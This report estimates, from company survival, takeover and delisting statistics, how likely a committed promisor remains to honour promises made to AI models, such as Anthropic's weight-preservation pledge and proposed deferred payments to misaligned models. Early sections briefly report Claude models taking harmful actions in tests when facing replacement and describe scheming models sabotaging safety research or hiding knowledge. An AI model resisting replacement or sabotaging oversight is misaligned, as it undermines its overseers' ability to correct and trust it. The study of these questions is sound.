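# How Long Companies, Owners and Chief Executives Last, and What That Implies for Promises Made to AI Models

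## What is being estimated, and the arithmetic it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make promises about how they will treat their models. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Researchers have proposed going further and promising AI models payment years later for cooperating now. Either promise is worth something only if, when it falls due, somebody still has the authority to keep it and still intends to.

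A promisor is the party that made a promise and that others expect to keep it. A committed promisor is a person or body that has the authority to keep the promise and still intends to. This report estimates the probability that a committed promisor exists after ten years, or after thirty. Much of the evidence comes from records, unrelated to AI, of how long companies survive, how often they change owners and how long chief executives stay.

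### What Anthropic promised

A model's weights are the numbers a neural network acquires in training, which determine how it responds to an input. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model again. Once the last copy is gone, nobody can restore the model exactly.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers all publicly released models and any model the company deploys for significant internal use from then on. The company also promised to interview each model at retirement about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. It had already tried this on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a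 support page. It made the commitment because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when faced with replacement, because users and researchers lose something when a model is retired, and, most speculatively, because the models might have interests of their own.

Anthropic did not commit to act on the preferences it records. It also did not commit to keep old models running, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, "retired" means that requests to the model fail. By late November 2026, the company had listed six models there as retired that year. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, left service exactly a year after the date in its version name. Models therefore go out of use quickly, while the promise to store them still has decades to run.

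In February 2026 the company added *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic had retired Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process, on 5 January, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. It also gave the model a newsletter, in response to an interest the model had expressed in its retirement interview. The newsletter would carry weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review and post but not edit. The update made no new general promise, and Anthropic declined to commit to similar steps for every later model.

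Anthropic has also restated the original promise in the long document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Unlike the November text, this version allows an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also goes further than the original, saying that Anthropic will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

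People disagree about how much a model gains when a promise to it is kept. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's measures excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other developers. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the precedent but doubts the direct benefit, comparing it to storing a person's DNA after death. A human later grown from that DNA would not be the dead person, and a stored copy of the weights might likewise fail to continue whatever being, if any, had interests while the model ran. The essay concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because weights encode a model's psychology and DNA does not encode a human's. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to taking models out of service at all, which even perfect storage would not address. Company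 records can help estimate only the chance that a promise will be kept, not how much the model would gain from it.

### Why a payer's staying power matters

The case for deferred payment starts with a model that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend, but is too weak to seize power. Such a model could still sabotage safety research or hide what it knows. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering it compensation, perhaps through a foundation, for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes and ceasing to sabotage. Most of the money would be held in escrow because the developer could not yet check whether the model had kept its side of the deal. Better tools might make that check possible later, if someone had stored the model's weights and the records of what it did. Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle,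 because the model may worry that humans will never pay, and it cannot itself go to court because an AI is not a legal person. The model therefore has reason to ask who will be in charge when the money is due.

### Four tests of whether a promisor remains

People who say that a company is "still there" may mean any of four things:

1. The legal entity exists.
2. The same owners control it.
3. The same chief executive runs it.
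4. Someone with authority still intends to keep the promise.

These tests can give different results after a friendly merger. Suppose a larger company buys the promisor, keeps it as a subsidiary and leaves its chief executive in place. The legal entity still exists and the same person runs it, but the ownership test fails on the day the deal closes because the power to direct the company has passed to a new owner (a change of control). Whether anyone still intends to keep the promise depends on what the new owner decides.

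| Event | Legal entity exists | Same owners control it | Same chief executive | Someone still intends to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly merger; company continues as a subsidiary | Yes | No | Possibly | Open |
| Chief executive resigns | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Founders list the company's shares but keep most votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Managers change their minds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
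| Bankruptcy and liquidation | No | No | No | Only if another body takes the promise on |

Anthropic went through the third of these events on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company had sold about 980 million shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The sale did not change who controls the company. Chief executive Dario Amodei and six other co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). A long-term benefit trust, which the company set up to protect its mission against financial pressure, elects four of the seven directors.

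That arrangement also allows control to change without a sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. If he is right, a few departures could change who controls the company, which normally requires a takeover.

Anthropic tied its November promise to the legal entity. Read literally, the commitment ends if a buyer absorbs the company, even if the buyer keeps every file. It stays in force if the company survives as a shell whose new owners have no interest in old models. A model would need to know whether anyone will act on the promise, and it can't learn that from whether the legal entity still exists.

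The intention to keep a promise can also fail while everything else stays in place. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should break its promise if a model turns out to have extremely dangerous capabilities, since thieves might steal the weights or an AI might smuggle them out. He concludes that the company should not have made the commitment. Intention can outlast the company if a successor takes over the promise and honours it. The survival of the legal entity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a committed promisor, although it is by far the easiest of the four to count. Public records date dissolutions, takeovers and new appointments, but the evidence for intentions is indirect.

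### From a yearly rate to a survival probability

The same formulas apply to the first three tests because each ends with an event that has a date. The annual hazard rate, h, is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. A rate of 5% removes 5% of the remaining companies each year, so the number lost falls as the group shrinks. The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that the event has still not happened after T years.

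Suppose someone counts once a year and finds that a share p of the remaining group has gone. The share 1 − p gets through each year, and getting through T years means doing so T times in a row:

S(T) = (1 − p)^T

Takeovers and resignations happen throughout the year, of course. Divide each year into n short intervals, each with a chance h/n of the event. The chance of getting through T years is then (1 − h/n)^(nT), and as the intervals shrink this approaches

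S(T) = exp(−hT)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The two formulas agree exactly when h = −ln(1 − p), with ln the natural logarithm. Strictly, p is the chance of the event within a year and h is the continuous rate that produces it. At low rates the distinction hardly matters: a p of 5% corresponds to an h of 5.13%. At high rates it does, and a p of 30% corresponds to an h of almost 36%.

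The half-life is the time by which half of a starting group has disappeared. Setting S(T) to one half and solving for T gives

half-life = ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h

If a company has a 5% chance each year of coming under new control, the chance that the same owners still control it after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After thirty years it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The half-life is 13.5 years. Putting h = 0.05 into the exponential formula gives 61%, 22% and 13.9 years instead. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in most historical rates.

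Small yearly risks compound over long periods. Tripling the time cubes the survival probability, so 60% becomes 21%. Doubling the yearly risk, h, squares the survival probability. At h = 0.10, the chance of survival is 37% after ten years and 5% after thirty.

We can use the same probabilities to calculate how large an uncertain offer must be to match a certain one. This calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the model values every extra dollar equally and expects payment only if the same owners remain. With a 60% chance of payment, the model would need an offer of about $167 to match $100 paid for certain. With a 21% chance, it would need about $466. Redwood Research accepts that a larger offer can make up for weak credibility, but adds that an implausibly large one may be harder to believe.

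Studies often report the share of companies left after several years but not a yearly rate. Rearranging the formula gives one: h = −ln S(T) / T. If 60% of a group remain after ten years, h is −ln(0.60) / 10, or about 0.051 per year.

All of this assumes that the rate stays constant, which it may not. If companies face a 10% yearly risk for their first five years and 3% after that, about 51% survive ten years and 28% survive thirty. An analyst with only the first ten years of data who assumed a constant rate would predict 13% survival at thirty years, less than half the true figure.

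### Reading rates out of company records

A base rate is how often an event happened in a comparable group, used as the starting estimate for a new case. If 12 of every 100 listed companies replaced their chief executive last year, the starting estimate for a listed company is 12% when we know nothing else about it.

The group is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgment. Anthropic is a newly listed company, a technology company and a company whose founders hold most of the votes, and these three classes may have quite different rates.

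A lifespan is censored when only part of it has been observed. A company that is ten years old and still trading when the data end has a lifespan of at least ten years. Analysts who drop such companies underestimate how long companies last. In a hypothetical record of four companies, one closed after three years, one closed after seven, and two were still open after ten. Together they were observed for thirty company-years, and two closed, so the hazard rate is about 6.7% a year. If that rate is constant, the average lifespan is fifteen years. An analyst who dropped the two open companies would get an average of five years.

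Competing risks are different ways of leaving a group, of which only the first to happen can be observed. A company that a rival absorbs in its eighth year cannot go bankrupt on its own in its twelfth. Hazard rates for separate exits add up, so annual rates of 1% for bankruptcy and 4% for acquisition give a 5% rate of leaving by either route. The probability of acquisition depends on both rates, because a company that goes bankrupt first can no longer be acquired. At these rates, buyers acquire 62% of companies within thirty years, compared with 70% if no company went bankrupt.

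Which exits to count depends on the test. Bankruptcy followed by liquidation ends the legal entity, whereas an acquisition may leave it intact under a new owner. A single "death rate" that counts both will overstate how often legal entities vanish. The same rate will also miss changes of ownership at every acquired company that the records still list as alive.

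## Estimating how long the company survives

Estimates of how long a company survives depend heavily on which companies an analyst counts. Survival probabilities are very different across three groups with usable records.

| Reference class | What counts as the end | Still there after ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US business establishments | The workplace no longer has employees | 35% | about 13% |
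| Listed North American companies | The company stops reporting sales, because it failed, merged or left the stock market | 52–60% | 18–30% |
| The world's 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 | The company closes, or a buyer or a government takes it over | about 92% | about 79% |

This spread comes partly from real differences in risk and partly from the differences shown in the second column, since a takeover counts as the end of a company in two of these records but usually not in the other.

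### New business establishments

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks private workplaces from the year they first report employees. Of those that opened in March 2013, 34.7% were still operating in March 2023. The closure rate was by far the highest in the first year, at 20.4%. In the tenth year, 7.7% of the remaining workplaces closed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) covers later years by following an older group of 569,419 workplaces for 23 years. Dividing each year's drop in the count by the previous year's count gives the closure rate at each age.

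| Years since opening | Share still open | Share of the remaining workplaces that closed in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 49.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 | 18.0% | 4.1% |

In *Business Employment Dynamics data*, Knaup and Piazza (2007) found the same pattern in a later group and identified the first four years as the critical period.

These rates vary little from one generation to the next, which makes the series a good source of base rates. After five years, 49.6% of the 1994 group and 50.6% of the 2013 group were still open. Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025) puts the figure at 51.6% for workplaces that opened in March 2019. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) calls the five-year survival of businesses launched in 2018 and 2019 the highest on record and suggests that pandemic loans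 and government stimulus helped. Even so, the record is only two percentage points above the 1994 figure.

Extrapolating this series at a constant rate underestimates long-term survival. The 2013 group's ten-year survival implies an average hazard of 10.6% a year, and at that rate about 4% would survive thirty years. Rim puts the actual share at around 13%. The constant-rate estimate is too low because it applies the heavy losses of the first few years to workplaces that have already survived them.

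For the same reason, we should ask how much longer an established business will last. Of the workplaces that opened in 1994 and reached their tenth birthday, 60% reached their twentieth. If 13% of all the workplaces that opened that year reach their thirtieth, about 39% of those that reached their tenth will have survived twenty more years.

Rim writes about companies, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts establishments. An establishment is usually a single physical location, whereas a firm is a legal business that may own many of them. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when a chain opens a new branch, the branch counts as a new establishment even though the firm has only expanded. If an AI developer opened a second office and closed it three years later, these statistics would record a birth and a death, even though the closure would not affect the developer's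 promises.

The figures can also overstate how long companies survive. According to the technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), statisticians link a workplace's records before and after a change of ownership, so a workplace that a buyer keeps open counts as surviving. The figures therefore don't show whether the original legal entity still exists or whether the same owners control it. They come closest to measuring company survival for small businesses with one site, where the firm and the establishment are the same. Most new establishments are small, and those that opened in 1994 had 7.3 employees on average. Ten-year survival also differs between sectors, from 24.5% in mining to 50.5% in agriculture. Information, the sector that includes software publishers, is near the bottom.

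### Listed companies

A promise from a company with thousands of employees and publicly traded shares needs a different reference class. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 companies that appeared between 1950 and 2009 in Compustat, a database of the accounts of listed North American companies. It counts a company as born in the year it first reports sales in the database, whatever its founding date, and as dead in the year it stops. A company that stops reporting for a few years and then resumes counts as having one life. Deaths include mergers and acquisitions, the most common cause, as well as bankruptcy, liquidation and departure from the stock market.

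Nearly 6,900 of the companies were already in the database in 1950 or were still there in 2009, including 160 that reported sales in all sixty years. Their lifespans are censored, meaning that the data don't show their full length. Daepp and colleagues estimated the half-life in four ways, and the largest difference between the estimates comes from how the methods treat these companies.

| Method | Estimated half-life |
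|---|---|
| Complete lifespans only | 7.0 years |
| Kaplan–Meier | 10.5 years |
| Nelson–Aalen | 10.8 years |
| Maximum likelihood with a constant rate | 11.9 years |

The first method uses only companies that entered and left within a period of observation. It fits an exponential curve to their lifespans and repeats this for longer and longer periods until the half-life settles at about seven years. Excluding companies that outlast the period biases the estimate downward, as Daepp and colleagues show with the companies that entered in 1975. It took almost twelve years for half of them to disappear, but leaving out those that survived to 2009 shortens that time by more than two years.

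With a constant rate, the maximum-likelihood estimate is simply the number of deaths divided by the company-years observed, which comes to 5.8% a year.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant rate. At each age it takes the companies still under observation, works out what share of them got through the year, and multiplies these shares together. Suppose there are four companies:

- The first closes after three years.
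- The second is still trading when its record ends after five years.
- The third closes after seven years.
- The fourth is still open after ten years.

Three of the four companies survive year three. Only two are still under observation in year seven, and one of them survives it. The estimated chance of surviving ten years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. The second company counts while it is under observation, then leaves the calculation without being treated as a death.

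The Nelson–Aalen method adds up the hazards instead of multiplying the chances of survival. In the example, the hazards of 1/4 and 1/2 sum to 0.75, so the estimated chance of survival is exp(−0.75), or 47%. The two methods give noticeably different results with four companies but nearly the same results with thousands, where the half-lives are 10.5 and 10.8 years.

To obtain half-lives from the last two methods, Daepp and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of results. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the full period is

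share gone after t years = 0.925 × (1 − exp(−0.074t))

At ten years this comes to 48%, leaving 52% of the companies alive. They repeated the work for 1975 to 2009 alone, because the earlier records are less reliable. Their published rates and curves give these survival probabilities:

| Method | Period | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1950–2009 | 56% | 18% |
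| Maximum likelihood | 1975–2009 | 60% | 22% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1950–2009 | 52% | 18% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1975–2009 | 55% | 29% |
| Nelson–Aalen | 1950–2009 | 53% | 19% |
| Nelson–Aalen | 1975–2009 | 56% | 30% |

The seven-year half-life implies a hazard rate of 9.9% a year, which would give a company a 37% chance of surviving ten years and a 5% chance of surviving thirty. A model that ignored the censored companies would therefore discount a thirty-year promise more than three times too heavily.

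The ten-year figures agree well enough to use, but the thirty-year figures are fragile because the curves assume that some companies last forever. In the formula above, the share of companies gone can never exceed 0.925, so 7.5% last forever. In the Kaplan–Meier curve for 1975 to 2009, the corresponding limit is 0.765, so 23.5% last forever, and they make up most of the 29% still alive after thirty years. These limits reflect companies that were still alive when the data ended, not companies known to last forever.

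Neither period is well suited to estimating thirty-year survival. The later one lasts only 35 years, so only companies that entered in its first five years could reach thirty before it ended. The full period is long enough, but Compustat contains almost no company deaths from the first twenty years of that period, and every company present in 1950 lasted at least nineteen years.

Changing the estimation method changes the half-life by years, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the maximum-likelihood half-life is 11.93 to 11.95 years, about a week wide, but it accounts only for chance variation among companies, given the method.

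Small differences in the annual rate at which companies disappear greatly change how many survive for centuries. Using a rate of 10%, Daepp and colleagues calculated that of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would survive one century and none would survive two. They acknowledge that this may conflict with the existence of companies several hundred years old. At their maximum-likelihood estimate of 5.8%, about 300,000 would survive one century and 900 would survive two.

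The causes of exit also matter for a promise tied to the legal entity. Bankruptcy and liquidation make up 8% of the recorded exits. Applying that share to the 5.8% exit rate gives a failure rate of about 0.5% a year, and 87% of companies would survive thirty years if they faced no other risk. But another 43% of exits are recorded as "other" or "unlisted". If all of those were failures too, the failure rate would be 3.0% a year and only 41% of companies would survive thirty years. The true survival rate could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

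### The giants of 1912

In *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"* (1999), the economic historian Leslie Hannah studied much larger companies over a much longer time. He listed the world's hundred largest mining and manufacturing companies by stock market value in 1912 and traced each one to 1995. Most had more than 10,000 employees. In terms of 1995 share prices, the smallest was worth about $3 billion and the largest about $90 billion.

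Of the 100 giants of 1912, 52 survived in some independent form in 1995. Over 83 years, that implies a hazard rate of −ln(0.52) / 83, or about 0.8% a year, and a half-life of 88 years. At this rate, 92% of companies survive ten years and 79% survive thirty. The rate fits earlier dates in the period reasonably well. For example, a quarter of the giants had disappeared after 33 years, which implies a rate of 0.9% a year.

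In a comment printed with Hannah's chapter, the management scholar Bruce Kogut reproduces Houssiaux's figures for the hundred largest French companies of 1912, a list that also includes shipping lines, department stores and water companies. Forty years later, 69 were unchanged, 16 had merged or restructured and 15 had dissolved. The implied rate is again about 0.9% a year.

Hannah's appendix gives the fate of every company. Of those that disappeared, buyers acquired 39, governments nationalised six, and three went bankrupt or into liquidation. One more was divided between a buyer and a successor that later became insolvent. These add up to 49, one more than in Hannah's summary table. He also reports that 29 of the hundred experienced "bankruptcy or similar", but some of the 29 also count as survivors, because the category includes nationalisation, extensive break-up and temporary bankruptcy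 protection. The oil company Texaco, for example, sought such protection in 1987 and was one of the best performers on the list.

The rate of 0.8% a year is a low estimate of how often a giant ceases to be the organisation that made a promise, because Hannah defines survival generously. Where companies merged and later separated, he ignores the years they spent merged. Bayer and BASF count as survivors, although both spent two decades inside the chemical combine IG Farben, which together with one steel group absorbed half of the German giants during the 1920s. If Bayer had made a promise that fell due in 1935, there would have been no independent Bayer to keep it. Hannah also counts an organisation as surviving when its managers moved it into a different business, so American Can survives as Travelers Group, a financial company. He concedes that a few survivors, such as the remains of Singer,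 were so small that they had practically disappeared.

### Whether age and size change the risk

The two modern records seem inconsistent on how age affects risk. The yearly risk for establishments falls from 20% to 4% as they get older, but Daepp and colleagues find that it hardly depends on age for listed companies.

Their paper describes several theories of how a company's risk of dying changes with age. Stinchcombe proposed in 1965 that young organisations die more often because they have yet to acquire skills and relationships. Brüderl and Schüssler found that West German businesses were relatively safe at first but became vulnerable once they had spent their starting capital. Others expect the risk to rise with age, as companies accumulate rules or as markets move away from what the companies do well. Coad argued that all of these effects are small departures from a constant rate, and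 Daepp and colleagues cite evidence from Italian, Spanish and French firms that supports him.

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sources start counting at different times. The bureau starts when a workplace first has employees, so its figures include the many new businesses that quickly fail. A company usually enters Compustat after it has survived that early period and sold shares to investors. The sale also brings in cash, which may be why fewer companies die in the first few years after listing than a constant rate would predict. A first estimate should therefore account for age if the company is a start-up, but can leave it out if the company is listed.

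In both classes of larger company, size is associated with longer survival. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they entered the database clearly tended to last longer. Hannah compares his giants with ordinary English companies of the late nineteenth century, which had a half-life of about seven years. The giants had 275 times the capital and lasted about twelve times as long. He concludes that a company must grow 23 times larger to add one year to its half-life, but this doesn't follow from his figures, which show a gain of more than seventy years for a 275-fold difference in size. The comparison also mixes different countries and periods, so it is better evidence that larger companies last longer than of how much longer they last.

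Fast growth may add to the risk. *Die Another Day*, by Reeves and Pueschel of the Boston Consulting Group, found that the listed companies most likely to disappear were those shrinking fastest, closely followed by those growing fastest. The association remained after they allowed for age, size, industry and profitability. However, they counted acquisitions as disappearances, so some fast growers may have disappeared because a buyer wanted them.

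### Whether companies now die younger

Reeves and Pueschel also make a larger claim that, if true, would mean all historical averages are too optimistic. They examined about 35,000 companies listed in the United States since 1950 and concluded that a company's risk of disappearing within five years had risen from 5% to 32% in half a century. These risks correspond to hazard rates of about 1.0% and 7.7% a year. The share of companies surviving thirty years would be 74% at the old rate and 10% at the new one.

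The 5% starting figure is a weak point. In a note, Reeves and Pueschel report that Compustat recorded no exits in the first fifteen years of their data, so their series of exits begins in 1965, about when the 5% applies. Daepp and colleagues found very few deaths before 1975 in the same database and attribute this to bias in the records. If companies that disappeared early are missing, the risk in 1965 will look far too low and the later rise far too steep, and we can't tell from these data how much of the rise is real.

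Their other measure, the average age at death, is also flawed, because it can fall even when the risk of dying at every age stays the same. A wave of new companies increases the number that die young. Reeves and Pueschel describe such a wave, when many small companies listed during the booms of the 1980s and 1990s.

They suggest that Daepp and colleagues' method may have hidden changes over time. This is a fair point, because the risk could be the same at every age and still rise from one decade to the next. But a steep rise should make survival look worse when the early decades are left out, and Daepp and colleagues' curves give slightly better ten-year survival for 1975 to 2009 than for the whole period. Since the two sets of data overlap heavily, this is only weak evidence against the trend. The rate at which Hannah's giants disappeared did not rise either. It was about 0.9% a year before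 1945 and 0.7% afterwards.

The recent five-year risk of 32% is more reliable than the trend, because it comes from decades when the database recorded exits properly. It implies that 46% of listed companies survive ten years, somewhat fewer than the 52% to 60% from Daepp and colleagues. A cautious analyst could use 46% as a low estimate.

### Lists of leading companies and famous survivors

A company can drop off a list of leading companies just because others have grown faster, so treating every company that has left the list as dead can understate survival. This applies to both the Fortune 500, which ranks US companies by revenue, and the S&P 500, an index of large listed US companies.

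The error can be large. Of the 1912 giants, 52 survived to 1995, but only 19 were still among the hundred largest. Treating every company that dropped off the list as dead would give 81 deaths instead of 48, and a hazard rate of 2.0% a year instead of 0.8%. The smallest company on the 1912 list would have had to grow four times as much as the US stock market to keep a place. The mining company Rio Tinto, which started in thirteenth place, shrank relative to the market but was still on the list at number 88.

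Judging from famous old companies leads to the opposite error, overestimating how long large companies last. Hannah cites a finding that 39% of the Fortune 500 in the mid-1990s were more than a century old, but this isn't a survival rate, because it leaves out the companies of the same age that had disappeared. Hannah avoided this problem by starting with a list of companies from 1912 and tracing what happened to them. His list therefore includes the largely forgotten Central Leather and Hohenlohe Iron and Steel as well as Procter & Gamble and Siemens.

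Everyday experience has a similar bias, because old businesses tend to be big. In March 2025, establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the US total but employed 38% of workers, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. Asking employees how old their workplace is would therefore overstate how long workplaces last.

### Choosing a class for a given company

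The choice of figures should depend on which event would end the promise. If the promise binds the legal entity, Daepp and colleagues' main figures understate survival, since an acquired company often continues as a subsidiary. If the promise depends on the company remaining independent, their figures are more accurate. The bureau's figures would then overstate survival for an older business, because they count a workplace as surviving when its owner sells it.

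The next step is to compare the company with others that were at the same stage when first observed. For a three-year-old AI start-up with a single office, the best starting point is establishments that had already reached their third year. In the 1994 group, 47% of these were still open ten years later, while 34% of all new establishments were still open ten years after opening. Once a company lists its shares, other listed companies are a better comparison, whatever the company's age.

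Anthropic is both a newly listed company and, by market value, a giant, but neither class is a good match. The giants on Hannah's 1912 list had been corporations for 32 years on average, and they had already survived the severe shakeout that followed the stock market booms and mergers around 1900. Hannah expects that a list from 1902, before the shakeout had finished, would have shown faster decline and earlier exits. Anthropic is about five years old, is growing very fast and sold its shares during an investment boom, so it resembles the giants of 1902 more than those of 1912.

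A reasonable first estimate for such a company starts from the survival rate for listed companies and adjusts it upwards for size, but stays below Hannah's rate. This gives a roughly 52% to 92% chance of surviving ten years as an independent company, and an 18% to 79% chance of surviving thirty. An analyst who wants a single number should choose one from the lower half of each range until the company has survived a downturn.

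## Estimating how often the company changes owners

If a promise depends on who controls the company, we need to know how often buyers acquire companies and how often control changes in other ways.

### Splitting exits by cause

Daepp and colleagues sorted the exits in their database of listed North American companies by recorded cause. Multiplying each cause's share of exits by the overall exit rate of 5.8% a year gives a rough rate for that cause.

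| Recorded cause | Share of exits | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% | 2.6% |
| Other | 28.0% | 1.6% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Privatisation | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout and new format (0.4% each) | 1.2% | 0.1% |

In a reverse acquisition, a private company goes public by merging with a listed one. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money.

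In these figures, acquisition is more than five times as common as bankruptcy and liquidation combined. Some of the companies recorded as "other" or "unlisted" probably had buyers too. The acquisition rate is 2.6% a year if none of them did and 5.1% if all of them did. If companies faced no other risk, 46% would go thirty years without a takeover at the lower rate and 22% at the higher rate. The same unexplained exits produced the wide range for failures in the previous section. Each exit can count as an acquisition or a failure but not both, so the two rates cannot both be at the top of their ranges.

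Daepp and colleagues also found that acquisitions, taken separately, happen at a roughly constant rate regardless of a company's age.

### The stock-exchange record

Stock-exchange data include a reason for nearly every exit. *The U.S. Listing Gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015) uses the share-price database of the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) to count US companies on the three main exchanges from 1975 to 2012. It records 17,303 delistings, or removals of a company's shares from the exchanges, and sorts them into three kinds. In a merger delisting, a buyer acquires the company. In a delisting for cause, the exchange removes a company that no longer meets its requirements, for example because its share price is too low. In a voluntary delisting, the company chooses to leave.

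| Average yearly rate | Merger | For cause | Voluntary | All delistings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1996 | 3.92% | 3.25% | 0.13% | 7.29% |
| 1997–2012 | 5.64% | 3.50% | 0.35% | 9.49% |
| Whole period | 4.64% | 3.35% | 0.22% | 8.22% |

At 4.64% a year, a company facing no other risk would have a 62% chance of going ten years without a takeover and a 24% chance of going thirty. This rate is nearly twice the 2.6% from the table of causes, but it is within the range that is possible given the unexplained exits. It is the better starting point for a US listed company because it leaves no large group of exits unexplained.

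The overall rate of 8.22% is a poor measure of how often control changes, because a company that loses its listing over a low share price may keep the same owners. Its shares may still trade outside the main exchanges. It can also keep publishing accounts, which may partly explain why Daepp and colleagues found a lower exit rate in a database of accounts.

These yearly rates stop in 2012, but *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics* (Eckbo and Lithell, 2023) uses the same database and reports 6,245 acquisitions of listed US companies between the end of 1996 and 2020. Doidge and colleagues counted 4,957 between 1997 and 2012, which leaves 1,288 for the following eight years, or 161 a year. There were about 3,600 listed companies at both the start and end of those eight years, so the merger rate was roughly 4.4% a year. The same method gives a rate of about 8% a year for all delistings. Both rates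 are lower than those around 2000, when merger activity was heavy, and close to the long-run averages.

More recent evidence is less exact but suggests that acquisitions are still important. In *The listing gap*, Stulz (2026) still names mergers as the biggest contributor to the high US delisting rate. In *Global delisting trends*, Liu (2025) examined 69 exchanges worldwide from 2010 to 2024 and attributed more than 60% of delistings to mergers and acquisitions. That figure is a share of delistings, so it can't be used as the yearly rate at which companies are acquired.

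The acquisition rate varies greatly by country. Doidge and colleagues compared the United States with 41 other countries from 1997 to 2012. Buyers acquired 6,367 listed companies in those 41 countries, but would have acquired about 21,400 at the US rate. The rate elsewhere was around 30% of the US rate, or a little under 2% a year. Although merger records may be less complete outside the United States, the US rate still needs adjusting before an analyst applies it to a company listed in Paris or Tokyo.

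### Newly listed companies

In *New lists*, Fama and French (2004) found that survival rates for newly public companies fell sharply as the number joining the major US exchanges rose from 156 a year in 1973–1979 to 549 a year in 1980–2001. The newcomers' profits also became more uneven, with more companies making heavy losses.

Doidge and colleagues followed later newcomers and found that the decline did not last.

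| Year of listing | Still listed after five years |
|---|---|
| Up to 1996 | 63% |
| 1997–2000 | 51% |
| 2001–2007 | 65% |

Companies that listed during the internet boom did much worse than those that listed before or after it. This is a warning for any company that lists during a boom, as Anthropic did, though most of the internet-boom companies were far smaller than Anthropic.

Among companies that had listed within the previous five years, mergers accounted for 40% of delistings before 1997 and 55% after 1996. Multiplying the later share by the group's overall delisting rate of 9.1% a year gives an acquisition rate of about 5% a year, compared with 6% for companies that had been listed longer. A recent listing therefore does little to protect a company from a takeover.

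According to the asset manager Eaton Vance, roughly half of public companies over the last century traded for ten years or less. This fits the overall delisting rate of 8.22% a year, which implies a half-life of about eight years. A short listing can end well for shareholders, in a takeover at a high price, or badly, in bankruptcy. Bessembinder (2018) found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* that most US common stocks since 1926 returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. A buyer may therefore be acquiring a successful company or a struggling one at a low price, and both are recorded as mergers.

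### Where the missing companies went

The United States had 8,025 listed companies in 1996, 4,102 in 2012 and 4,315 in 2023. Doidge and colleagues compared these counts with the number that other countries' experience would predict, given US income, growth and legal protection for shareholders. They call the shortfall the US listing gap and put it at 5,436 companies in 2012. By 2023 it had reached 7,162, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Doidge is a professor. *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap is still widening, though slowly.

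Doidge and colleagues attribute 54% of the gap to fewer companies joining the exchanges and 46% to more companies leaving. Mergers drove the increase in departures. If the merger rate after 1996 had stayed at its earlier average, there would have been 1,655 fewer delistings by 2012. Voluntary departures were too rare to matter much, despite widespread concern that new regulation in 2002 was driving companies off the exchanges.

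Some economists read the gap as a sign that listing has become less worthwhile. Eckbo and Lithell object that most of the missing companies stayed in the stock market as parts of the listed companies that bought them. To show this, they count each listed company together with the companies it has bought, including private ones that were large enough to have listed themselves. When an acquirer leaves the exchange, they remove its acquisitions from the count, unless another listed company bought the acquirer.

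The number of listed companies fell by 3,692 between 1996 and 2020 on the ordinary count, but by only 84 on the adjusted count. Mergers between two listed companies explain about two-thirds of the difference, and purchases of private companies explain the rest.

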